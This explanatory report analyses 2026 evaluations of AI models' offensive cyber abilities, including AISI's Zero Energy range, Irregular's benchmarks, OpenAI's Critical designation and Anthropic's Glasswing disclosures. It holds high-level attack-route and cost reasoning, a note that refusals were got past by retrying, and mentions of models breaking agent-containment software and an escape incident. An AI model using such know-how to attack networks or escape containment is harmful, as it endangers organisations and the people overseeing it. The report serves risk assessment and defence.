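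AISI also runs smaller tests called capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must break into a prepared system and retrieve hidden text. Before April 2025 no model could complete the expert-level tasks. A year later Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. These tasks test each skill separately, whereas an attack on a company combines dozens of steps across several machines. A model that is good at every step may still fail during a long attack.

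### The Last Ones

AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a small company network of about 20 machines in four subnets. The attack has 32 steps, from surveying the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The attacker starts with access to the network, roughly where Tilbrook's intruder is after logging in with the clerk's password. The builders planted weaknesses that lead from one step to the next, so a complete route always exists.

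In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview later finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish. gentic.news reports that it succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, while *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, which covers AISI's later results, reports 3 of 10. The later count is the better one to use, but the difference hardly matters, because a model that succeeds 30% of the time will succeed in exactly two of ten runs 23% of the time and exactly three 27% of the time. Chance is a less likely explanation for the improvement in Mythos Preview, since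 such a model would succeed in six or more runs only about 5% of the time. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's main conclusion from the GPT-5.5 result was that the recent gains were not confined to one family of models.

The range had no defenders or defensive software, which made it easier to attack in that respect than most company networks, and models weren't penalised for actions that would set off alerts. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access. It couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Tilbrook is small, and its single undivided network would be simpler to cross than the range's four subnets. Its main advantage over the range is the outside company that reads its alerts.

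### What the token budget buys

AISI limited each run to 100 million tokens. An agent uses them quickly because it typically rereads much of its earlier work before each new step. The models got further along the chain as they used more tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit. AISI expects that it would have got further with a larger budget. Its average of 22 steps under this limit is therefore a poor guide to how far it would get if an attacker paid for more tokens.

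A run that uses the whole budget costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The Decoder reported that Mythos Preview could cost five times as much as an Opus model, or about $425 a run. At 3 successes in 10, an attacker would need an average of 3.3 runs for one complete takeover, costing about $1,400. At 6 in 10, the cost falls to about $700. If an expert's week costs $5,000, as in the Tilbrook example, 20 hours of the expert's time costs $2,500. Mythos Preview was already cheaper than the expert in spring 2026, at least on a network where failed attempts had no consequences.

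The need for computation protects a simulated company network much less than it protects an encryption key. Ten times the computing budget makes no practical difference to a search of 2¹²⁸ keys. On a network with a planted attack route, there are few enough sensible things to try that a larger budget takes the agent noticeably further.

### Cooling Tower

AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical machinery. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested got stuck among the range's ordinary office-type computers, so the test did not measure how well it could attack the industrial equipment. The newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts and was the first model to do so.

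Intruders often reach industrial machines through ordinary ones, so the result matters to factories and utilities that connect the two. It applies much less to a plant that keeps its safety computers off the network. The success rate is also uncertain, because three successes in ten give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

Anthropic and OpenAI can refuse requests, monitor use and close accounts. The developer of an open-weight model gives up most of these options on release. Defenders therefore have until open-weight models catch up to prepare.

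In mid-2026, AISI measured how far open-weight models lag behind the leading models, using 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and a set of cyber ranges. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, did about as well on the short tasks as the best models released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, one of the ranges, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released nearly seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

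In the range tests, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the skill for a particular step or couldn't keep a long plan going. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not the strongest model at the time. AISI has fewer ranges than short tasks, so it treats the range results as weaker evidence for the size of the lag.

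The open-weight models are much cheaper to run. A run with the full 100 million tokens costs an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could buy about 70 DeepSeek runs for the price of one with Opus 4.6. The extra runs would help if the failures came from bad luck, but very little if the model stalls at the same step every time.

Refusals barely affected the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes declined a short task, but AISI got past this by retrying it a few times.

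AISI warned that the measurement doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The measurement also predates AISI's planned tests of Kimi K3, an open-weight model. AISI and its US counterpart made a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 that July (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

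### Zero Energy: a network with no planted route

After the April results, AISI expected that undefended ranges would soon be too easy to show differences between the strongest models. It built several harder ones in consultation with Britain's NCSC. The hardest so far is Zero Energy, which AISI spent five months designing, building and securing with the security company SpecterOps. AISI published the results on 1 December 2026.

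Zero Energy simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separate Active Directory forests in the network, one for the company's offices, one for managing its systems and one for research. Active Directory is Microsoft's software for the job that Tilbrook's directory server does, and a forest is a separate installation with its own accounts and administrators. An intruder who took over Tilbrook's one directory server would control the whole firm, but one who took over Zero Energy's office forest would still have no administrator's rights over the research computers.

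The network had other defences that Tilbrook lacks. Administrators did their most sensitive work from a dedicated workstation, which keeps their credentials off the ordinary computers that an intruder is likely to capture first. Machines signed or encrypted their messages to each other, so an intruder on the network couldn't easily alter them. The computers also ran endpoint protection.

The largest change from The Last Ones was that AISI did not deliberately build in a way through. NCSC specialists helped review the design, and the reviewers found no complete route to the goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. To finish the range, an agent would have to find a route that the people who built and checked the network didn't know about.

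Each agent started on a machine with network access and security-testing tools but no login for the company's systems. AISI gave it no guidance beyond its goal, which was to obtain the password hash of the main administrator's account in the research forest. Many Windows systems accept this hash as proof of identity, so anyone who has it can often act as the administrator without knowing the password.

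### The results

AISI tested three OpenAI models. GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, reached it in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
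| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, less than the limit on The Last Ones. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The longest took nearly 59 hours, according to Tecnoandroid's *GPT 6.2 Astra buca una rete protetta in 5 ore*. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model between 10 and 13 November (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). The costs are estimates from OpenAI's public prices. They leave out the computers that hosted the network and the system that supervised the agents, most of which a real attacker wouldn't need.

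Twelve successes in a row is strong evidence of reliability under these conditions. If the model's true success rate were below 78%, it would achieve such a streak less than 5% of the time. Some press coverage contrasted the five-hour run with the five months that people spent on the range, but as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, they spent those months building the range, not attacking it. A fair comparison would have skilled people attack the same network for a similar time.

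The jump from no successes to complete success may reflect only a moderate improvement in the model, because gains at each step compound over a long attack. Suppose the route has ten hard steps, and a failure at any of them ends the run. A model that gets each step right 50% of the time finishes about one run in a thousand. At 80% it finishes one in nine, and at 99% it finishes nine in ten. Real agents can retry a failed step, so the calculation is rough, but it shows why results on a range can change suddenly between models. Thesis9 reports AISI's caveat that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

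### How the models found a way

Besides trying known techniques in turn, the agents "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" and built or repaired their own tools, according to AISI's technical report, which Zorz quotes. They drew on network protocol analysis, operating system internals and cryptography. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

The Zero Energy result bears on the most alarming meaning of "superhuman", an attacker that finds ways in that no person would. Experts reviewed Zero Energy and found no complete route, but two models then found one in all 23 finished runs. That is better evidence of such an ability than completing The Last Ones, where people had built in the solution. But reviewing a design is a different job from attacking a running network for 15 hours with the freedom to experiment. The reviewers also missed an error in the set-up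 that a human attacker might well have found. The result shows that the models can do original work that these specialists hadn't done, but it doesn't show that no specialist could do it.

The result also bears on how OpenAI classifies its models. Its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, put a model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. AISI considers its results to support OpenAI's view that both Astra models are at this level. Zero Energy is relevant mainly to the ability to devise a new attack, because it was a single simulated network and the models' work there can't show what they would find across many real systems.

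### Which caveats flatter the models

The test conditions differed from those of a live attack in several ways, some of which matter much more than others.

The most important limitation of this result is a mistake in the range itself. Zorz reports that a misconfigured router let the models forge connections that appeared to come from inside the network. The models could then reach protected internal services, including the servers that control logins, without first breaking into any of the company's outward-facing machines. AISI described this as starting from "a position of assumed compromise" (quoted in Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The models still had no credentials, but the result is not evidence that they could get through a properly configured filter from the internet. It also doesn't weaken the argument that a closed port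 stays closed however clever the attacker is.

The mistake is also slight evidence against the defenders. Specialists designed this network to be secure, had it reviewed, and still left an error in the device that separated the inside from the outside. Most companies spend much less effort checking their routers. An agent that probes every connection may find such errors in real networks too, although it could only probe from the position the company's defences left it in.

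The network had automatic endpoint protection, but no security operations team, human or AI, was monitoring it. This also makes the models' results look much better. Fifteen hours of experiments, many of them presumably failures, would leave a lot of evidence in the logs. AISI didn't test whether anyone would notice it in time, or whether the models could have left less of it.

AISI turned off a group of Windows protections, including Credential Guard, because they didn't work well on simulated machines running inside other simulated machines. Credential Guard keeps stored login secrets in a separate, protected part of a computer's memory, where even an intruder with administrator's rights can't easily read them. Recent business versions of Windows turn it on by default on suitable computers. The agents were trying to get an administrator's credential, and intruders often use stolen credentials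 to move between machines, so Credential Guard could have removed some of the agents' options. How much it would have slowed them depends on the routes they took. Without these protections, the range is weaker than a well-kept modern network and, in this respect, about as strong as an older one like Tilbrook's.

The patches were also out of date. AISI ran the test in November with updates from before September 2026, so software makers had already fixed some of the flaws on the range. This probably improved the models' results only a little, because they had no internet access and couldn't look up what the newer patches had repaired. Many real companies are also at least two months behind on patches. AISI had kept internet access off after pausing its riskiest tests over an incident earlier in the year, described in its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*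 (2026).

Zero Energy's network was small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations now rely on outside cloud services to manage logins. This could have helped the models, because a small network takes less time to explore and the agents never had to get past a cloud provider's security. The test could also have been harder than attacking a real company, because Zero Energy had no staff who open malicious emails, no forgotten test servers and no outdated software. The result doesn't transfer directly to a company whose logins depend on a cloud service.

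AISI also stopped each run when the agent obtained the administrator's hash, so it didn't test whether the models could then copy the research or damage the systems. An administrator can normally read and change files, so this would probably have been easier than the earlier stages, at least with nobody to interrupt it.

### Safeguards, and who could use this ability

AISI tested the models without the refusals and filters that OpenAI applies to its public versions, and *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the results don't reflect performance with those safeguards on. This caveat differs from the others because it affects who can use the ability, not how large it is. A criminal with an ordinary account would have to get past the safeguards first, but someone who stole the model's files or an employee with access to an unrestricted version would not.

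The protection also lasts only until an equally capable model is available without safeguards. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one would match it between January and April 2027, or between March and July if the delay is as long as it was in 2025. These dates are rough because AISI measured the delay before the Astra models existed. A model that needs a data centre to run is also harder for a criminal to use than one that fits on a single computer. But many companies would struggle to divide their networks and replace their old equipment before a matching model is released.

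### Why AISI calls the result a floor

The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reports that AISI called its findings a conservative estimate that "should be read as a floor, not a ceiling". This is consistent with the earlier caveats that the results flatter the models, because those caveats concern how hard the network was. AISI was estimating how much the models could do on a network of that kind, and there are good reasons to think that it didn't see all of it.

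AISI noted that better supporting software for the agent, a larger budget or directions from a human expert could all improve the results. It didn't measure how much the models would help a skilled person, though a criminal group with some expertise would probably use them that way. Both Astra models solved the range in every completed run, so their results differ only in time and cost, and the test can't show how much harder a network either could have handled.

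So the result is a lower bound on the models' skill when they start with a foothold and no one tries to stop them. Against a company with a properly configured router and an alert security team, their success rate could be much lower than 100%.

### From a range to a live network

People who say an AI could take over the internet combine three claims. Of these, Zero Energy most supports the claim that the AI can get through defences. Given a foothold, a current model can cross a network with better internal security than most small firms have, without human guidance. Peter Haigh of Britain's NCSC similarly said that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

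At $168 a run, computation costs very little compared with what an intrusion can earn, at least for a single company. In the Tilbrook example, where the firm would pay a ransom of $20,000, an attacker who spent $168 on each attempt would make money if more than about one attempt in 120 succeeded. The $50 invented for an agent's run in that example is also what GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run cost against a much better defended network.

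Such a model would still run slowly if an attacker used hijacked home computers. The chain of 80 machines described earlier takes 2.4 seconds to write each new token. If only 1% of the 73.1 million tokens were newly written and the rest were text the agent reread, the writing alone would take about 20 days.

Zero Energy gives almost no information about whether the models can stay unseen, and the need to do so is the biggest difference between a watched network and the range. The longer a run takes, the more time defenders have to detect it. Suppose they have a fixed chance of noticing the intruder and cutting it off in each hour that it is active. The table shows the chance that a run finishes before they do so, for the fastest run and the two median times.

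| Chance per hour of being caught | 5.3 hours | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 86% | 65% |
| 5% | 76% | 45% | 11% |
| 10% | 57% | 20% | 1% |
| 20% | 31% | 3% | under 0.01% |

Speed makes a modest difference against an inattentive defender (first row). A defender with a 10% chance per hour of stopping a run would stop nearly every run that lasted GPT-6 Astra's median time, but only four in five that lasted the median time of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released about two months later. The percentages are invented, and a faster agent might make more noise in each hour. Still, the calculation shows why a security team that was good enough against one model may not be good enough against the next, even if the next model is no better at hiding.

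The calculation also shows two ways to make an agent easier to catch. Filters between parts of the network force it to take more steps, which lengthens the run, and good monitoring raises the chance of catching it in each hour. Tilbrook has neither the filters nor anyone who would act quickly on a weekend. Even GPT-6.2 Astra's slowest run would fit easily between two weekly visits from Tilbrook's contractor.

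Even a low success rate would be worrying if the attacker could choose from many targets. At the 20% success rate in the middle of the table, attacking 100 companies would cost about $16,800 at the median price, or $840 per success. The other 80 companies would have caught an intruder, and some would warn others.

### What the trend in task length adds

A range gives one result for each model, so it is a poor way to measure how fast models are improving. AISI instead estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete 80% of the time, and tracks how it grows from one model to the next. Task length is based on how long the task takes human experts.

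In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and it later reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had "substantially exceeded" that trend, according to The Decoder. Britain's business secretary, Liz Kendall, gave a figure of four months in an open letter in April, according to Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*.

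Suppose a model can reliably do cyber tasks that take an expert one hour. At the earlier estimate of a doubling every eight months, models would take nearly three years to reach 20-hour tasks, the length of The Last Ones. At the later estimate of 4.7 months, they would take about 20 months. A defender who planned in late 2025 using the earlier estimate would have expected over a year more to prepare than the later one allowed.

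The trend supports the view that the Zero Energy result is part of steady, fast progress and not a quirk of one unusual range. But the newest models complete so many of AISI's tasks that the suite has too few long ones to measure them, so the estimates for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are very uncertain. According to The Decoder, nobody could yet tell whether the two models' results marked a new, faster trend or a single jump. The time a task takes a human is also only a rough guide to its difficulty for a model, since a tedious job may be easy for a model and a short puzzle hard.

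Zero Energy can't be placed on the trend line either, because AISI couldn't precisely measure how much harder it is than The Last Ones. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range. Two did the first time AISI used it. The people who measure these abilities most closely have made several wrong forecasts in a little over a year, and all of them were too low.

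AISI's post added that there is "currently no evidence" that the acceleration will slow down, which is true, but the tests would have trouble showing a slowdown if one had begun. When the best models complete nearly every task in a suite and every run on a range, the next model can't score much higher, whether it is slightly better or far better. AISI plans to test models from other companies on Zero Energy and to run a new version with starting points outside and inside the network. The outside start will be more useful for the dispute, because it will show whether the models can get past a filter that works.

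## Tests on real software and devices

AISI's Zero Energy network ran real Microsoft software, but AISI had turned off some of its protections and left out the newest patches. A more direct test is to give a model a current product, such as a phone or a database, and ask it to break in. Nobody plants a weakness, so the model has to find one the makers missed.

### Breaking into products as sold

Irregular, a security lab that tests AI models for their developers, built a benchmark on this idea, described in *FrontierCyber*. Every challenge fixes the system to attack, the goal, and the model's starting position and resources. In one challenge, the model controls an app with no special permissions on a real phone and must use it to get a file out of the phone's downloads folder. In another, the model must write a web page that takes control of any browser that opens it. Each system contains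 hidden text that the model can reach only by achieving the goal, so success doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

In the September 2026 results, reported in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (seven challenges) | 0% | 0% |
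| All 226 | 15% | 38% |

Irregular predicts the difficulty before any model runs, based on features such as how closely experts have already examined the code and how many flaws an attacker would probably have to combine. The predictions were not very accurate here, since Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Irregular advises reading the results across the whole suite because any single prediction can be wrong, so the overall counts are better evidence than the breakdown by difficulty.

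The Elite result is weak evidence of a limit on ability because it rests on only seven challenges. A model with a one-in-five chance of solving each challenge would still fail all seven about a fifth of the time. Irregular concluded more broadly that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

Not all of the 86 solutions involved a zero-day, because some challenges use an older version of a product with a known flaw and test whether the model can turn that flaw into a working exploit. Irregular labels these challenges separately but hasn't published how many Astra solved. Irregular did describe several zero-days in general terms. One, in a widely used open-source database, let an attacker who could reach the server over the network run commands on it. Another, on an up-to-date phone, let an app with permission only to read text messages change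 or delete them.

Astra also found a zero-day in a common browser, but Irregular had turned off the browser's sandbox, which keeps a web page's code away from the rest of the computer. On an ordinary computer, an attacker would have needed a second flaw to get past the sandbox.

Results from different dates are hard to compare because the benchmark changes along with the products in it. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges, or 10%, in an earlier round. In September it solved 15% of a larger set. Irregular warns against comparing models unless they faced the same version of the benchmark at the same time, since a secret flaw may have become public in between. The comparison of Astra's 86 solved challenges with Sol's 34 meets that condition. Comparing Astra's 86 with Sol's earlier 19 would overstate the improvement.

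### Longer attacks, and who ran the tests

Irregular's CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage attack, recovering from failures along the way. Astra succeeded in 59% of its attempts on average and Sol in 27%. Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once, and Sol solved six. At the end of 2025, every model with a published result had scored zero.

*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve a CyScenarioBench scenario in Irregular's tests. GLM-5.2, which AISI had also tested, solved none. Neither model solved a FrontierCyber challenge. They found promising leads in real products but did not turn any into a working attack. An attacker with only open-weight models could therefore do much less against current products in mid-2026 than Astra could in September.

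Irregular worked with OpenAI, which made both Astra and Sol, to test the two models, and thanked the company for its commitment to testing. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes Irregular as working closely with OpenAI, Anthropic and governments. A lab that depends on developers for early access to models has a reason to stay on good terms with them. This matters less here than it would for a verdict on the product's safety, because the failures against hardened targets make the model look weaker and the successes make it look more dangerous. The greater problem is that outsiders can't repeat the tests, because publishing the challenges would reveal unpatched flaws.

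### What OpenAI means by "Critical"

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI confirmed the designation when it released the model on 3 September. The level requires either zero-day exploits for "many hardened real-world critical systems", built without human help, or a new kind of attack on hardened targets.

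The weakest evidence in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) comes from public benchmarks. Astra got full marks on ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser and asks it to exploit them. OpenAI warns that Astra may have learned about some of these flaws in training. In one task, it failed with the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw, and succeeded with that. OpenAI therefore built a version with flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did far better than Sol on this version, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

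Sandbox Bench, a test with 22 targets, bears more directly on network defence. The targets resemble software that OpenAI uses to contain its own AI agents, including programs that open various file formats and proxies that control outgoing traffic. All but one of the vulnerabilities were zero-days. Astra broke into ten targets and Sol into one. Astra got through one of the three proxies, the kind of component that people discussing the July 2026 escape had blamed. OpenAI puts further barriers around its containment software.

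Makers of closed software can no longer expect the difficulty of reading compiled code to give them much protection from attackers without the source code. In a test on 262 compiled programs from a benchmark whose code had never been public, Astra met every objective within four attempts on 99.2% of them, compared with 68.7% for Sol.

OpenAI's best evidence for the designation comes from tests on two real products, a widely used browser and an operating system kernel. Its experts gave Astra a goal, the source code, ordinary research tools and internet access, and let it run up to 64 helper agents. The experts monitored it for safety and checked the results but gave it no ideas.

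- Browser: after 29 hours Astra had an attack that escaped the sandbox, but the experts then found that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.
- Kernel: within 12 hours Astra had a working exploit against a hardened set-up. It gave a user who already had access to the machine greater rights, so it would help an intruder after entry but would not let one in from the internet.

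These results seem to conflict with Irregular's finding that no fully hardened target fell. Different test conditions probably explain part of the conflict. OpenAI's model had the source code, internet access and well over a day for the browser, while Irregular ran its tests without internet access. The two organisations may also mean different things by "hardened". OpenAI's test better represents an attacker with the source code and several days of computing, at least for open-source products.

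Even so, OpenAI reported only two successes and didn't say how many other products its experts had tried, so nobody can calculate a success rate. The September evidence shows that Astra could break some hardened products without human guidance, which is already serious, but the claim that it could break many of them went beyond what OpenAI had published. A designation that triggers stronger precautions should perhaps come before proof, and OpenAI had tightened its internal controls in August while still uncertain. The Zero Energy result later added support for the condition about new attacks.

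On 27 October a different developer, Anthropic, reported that an unreleased Claude model had built working attacks on Chrome, Apple's Safari browser, Android, Windows and Linux. Kumari reports in *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari* that opening a web page in a standard copy of Chrome on a Mac was enough for the attack to start another program on the computer. Mynavi News reports in *Anthropicの未公開AI、複数の脆弱性を組み合わせた攻撃コードを開発* (2026) that the Linux attack gave an outsider full control of a server without logging in, though only if the server used a particular networking feature. The Windows attack could only crash machines, and the Android one required physical access to the phone.

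The tests took place in a laboratory, and Root.cz's *Nepublikovaný model Anthropicu sestavil exploity pro Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows i Linux* notes no sign that anyone independent has repeated them. The evidence for the flaws themselves is stronger than the evidence for the full attacks. Google gave 62 reported Chrome flaws official identifiers and fixed them, and its release notes credit Anthropic's researchers and Claude for some of the fixes. By the end of October, two developers had each reported breaking a current browser with little human help. That makes a claim about "many" hardened systems more plausible than it was in September, although the evidence still comes mainly from the companies that built the models.

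### Giving defenders the model first

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 instead of releasing Mythos Preview to the public. Anthropic (2026) said that AI models could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting flaws. It wanted the makers of important software to search their own code before attackers had such a model. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation.

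Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that about 50 partners found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws in a month. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not publish how many of the ten thousand flaws had been independently confirmed or how many the partners had fixed.

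There are better figures for open-source software, where Anthropic ran the search itself. By May, Mythos Preview had scanned more than 1,000 projects and flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities, of which it rated 6,202 high or critical. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of the serious ones. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) as serious as the model had rated them. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who are often volunteers, and they had patched 75. A fix for a serious flaw took two weeks on average. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

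A high share of the reported flaws were real, but maintainers often rated them less severe than Claude did. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found that, among flaws rated by both, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. A maintainer may know that nobody can reach the flawed code from outside, or that the project never promised protection against that kind of input. A team with limited time would do better to trust the model on whether a flaw exists than on how urgent it is.

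Quality also depends on whether a person checks a finding before it is reported. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) notes that the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. The reports came from Anthropic's automated scanner, whose findings no person has reviewed, so they can't be compared directly with the 90.6%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data and has an interest in the subject, but his counts come from Anthropic's public records.

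### Could a smaller model have found them?

Critics doubted that Mythos Preview was special enough to justify restricting it, and some claimed that smaller open-weight models could reproduce some of its findings. If so, restricting it would delay attackers very little. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier called the belief that Mythos is better at finding vulnerabilities than other models "just not true", and complained that Anthropic had released too few details for anyone to check. His short post doesn't include a comparison of its own.

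Results from the British government's pilot partly support him. The government reported that many leading and near-leading models do about equally well at scanning code when people break the work into small, well-defined tasks. Other teams were also finding the same flaws. VulnCheck describes a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that the security firm AISLE found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it.

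Recognising a flaw in code that someone has already singled out is much easier than finding it among millions of lines. A model that passes the easier test may raise too many false alarms on a whole program to be of much use. Mozilla's tenfold increase over Opus 4.6 suggests that the better model mattered for searching a large program, though the company may also have spent more effort the second time. The models differ most in exploitation, where Kimi K3 failed every FrontierCyber challenge. Smaller models probably give attackers many of the same leads, but far fewer finished attacks.

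### A contest and a government trial

The AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US military's research agency DARPA, tested systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. It ended in August 2025, before most of the models discussed here existed. The seven finalists' systems searched 54 million lines of real open-source code in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), they together found 54 of the flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68% of those planted and 80% of those found). Older reports give lower percentages because the organisers originally counted 70 planted flaws.

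The systems submitted patches after 45 minutes on average, at about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. CyberScoop reports that six were in C code and twelve in Java. The systems patched eleven of the Java flaws and none of those in C. The sample is small, but it suggests that real C code was harder to repair than the results on planted flaws had indicated, and much of the internet's oldest infrastructure is written in C.

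The contest also left out some steps of a real repair. A program checked and scored each patch, and nobody had to persuade a maintainer to accept it or ask millions of users to install it. The 45 minutes therefore measure how fast a machine can write a patch, and are not comparable to the two weeks that Glasswing's serious flaws took to fix.

The UK government used AI to look for security flaws in its own public code, in weekly sessions held over a month across nine public bodies. Participants made 407 findings and spent £13,000 on tokens, or about £32 per finding. The most serious findings could have let outsiders bypass logins, read data or run their own code. One was in a key digital service's old automated process, which a stranger could have triggered by posting a comment.

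The teams fixed all the critical findings and saw no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407. The government did not publish how many of the rest were real or fixed, or how long the repairs took. Some of the findings were harmless because another protection already covered them. One team used a chain of AI agents in which each stage challenged the one before it, and a person then checked every line of the results. The £13,000 does not include the cost of that person's time. Since the code was public, an attacker could have run the same search for about the same price, without having to confirm the harmless findings or repair anything.

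### Where the work piles up

The table compares the results, with the scan of open-source projects given at two dates.

| Programme | Found | Confirmed | Fixed | Time to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing partners, May 2026 | over 10,000 serious flaws | not published | not published | not published |
| Open-source scan, May 2026, serious flaws | 6,202 candidates | 1,587 of 1,752 checked | 75 of 530 reported | two weeks on average |
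| Open-source scan, November 2026, all flaws | 37,966 candidates | 94.2% of those checked, by Anthropic's count | 629 of 5,087 reported | not published |
| AI Cyber Challenge, planted flaws | 54 of 63 | 54 | 43 | 45 minutes to submit a patch |
| AI Cyber Challenge, real flaws | 18 | 18 | 11 patches written | not published |
| UK government trial | 407 | not published | all critical ones | not published |

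By early November, Anthropic had sent maintainers about 13% of the flaws its models had flagged in the open-source scan, and maintainers had patched about 12% of those they received. The number of patches is disputed. Anthropic (2026) reported 629 on its dashboard on 2 November, while VulnCheck counted 217 in the company's more detailed public ledger a week later. The ledger may leave out fixes whose details are still secret, but Garrity had found other mismatches in the records in September. Even by the higher count, fewer than 2% of the flagged flaws had been patched.

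The backlog of unpatched flaws seems to have grown between May and November. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patches by 22 May. Over the next 164 days, Anthropic reported another 3,491 flaws and maintainers patched 532.

- Reports per patch: 3,491 ÷ 532 ≈ 6.6
- Flaws reported but not patched: 1,499 in May, 4,458 in November
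- Time to clear that backlog at 532 patches per 164 days: about 1,370 days, or nearly four years

The last figure measures the mismatch and is not a forecast. It assumes that Anthropic sends no more reports and counts every repair, though Anthropic says it probably misses some.

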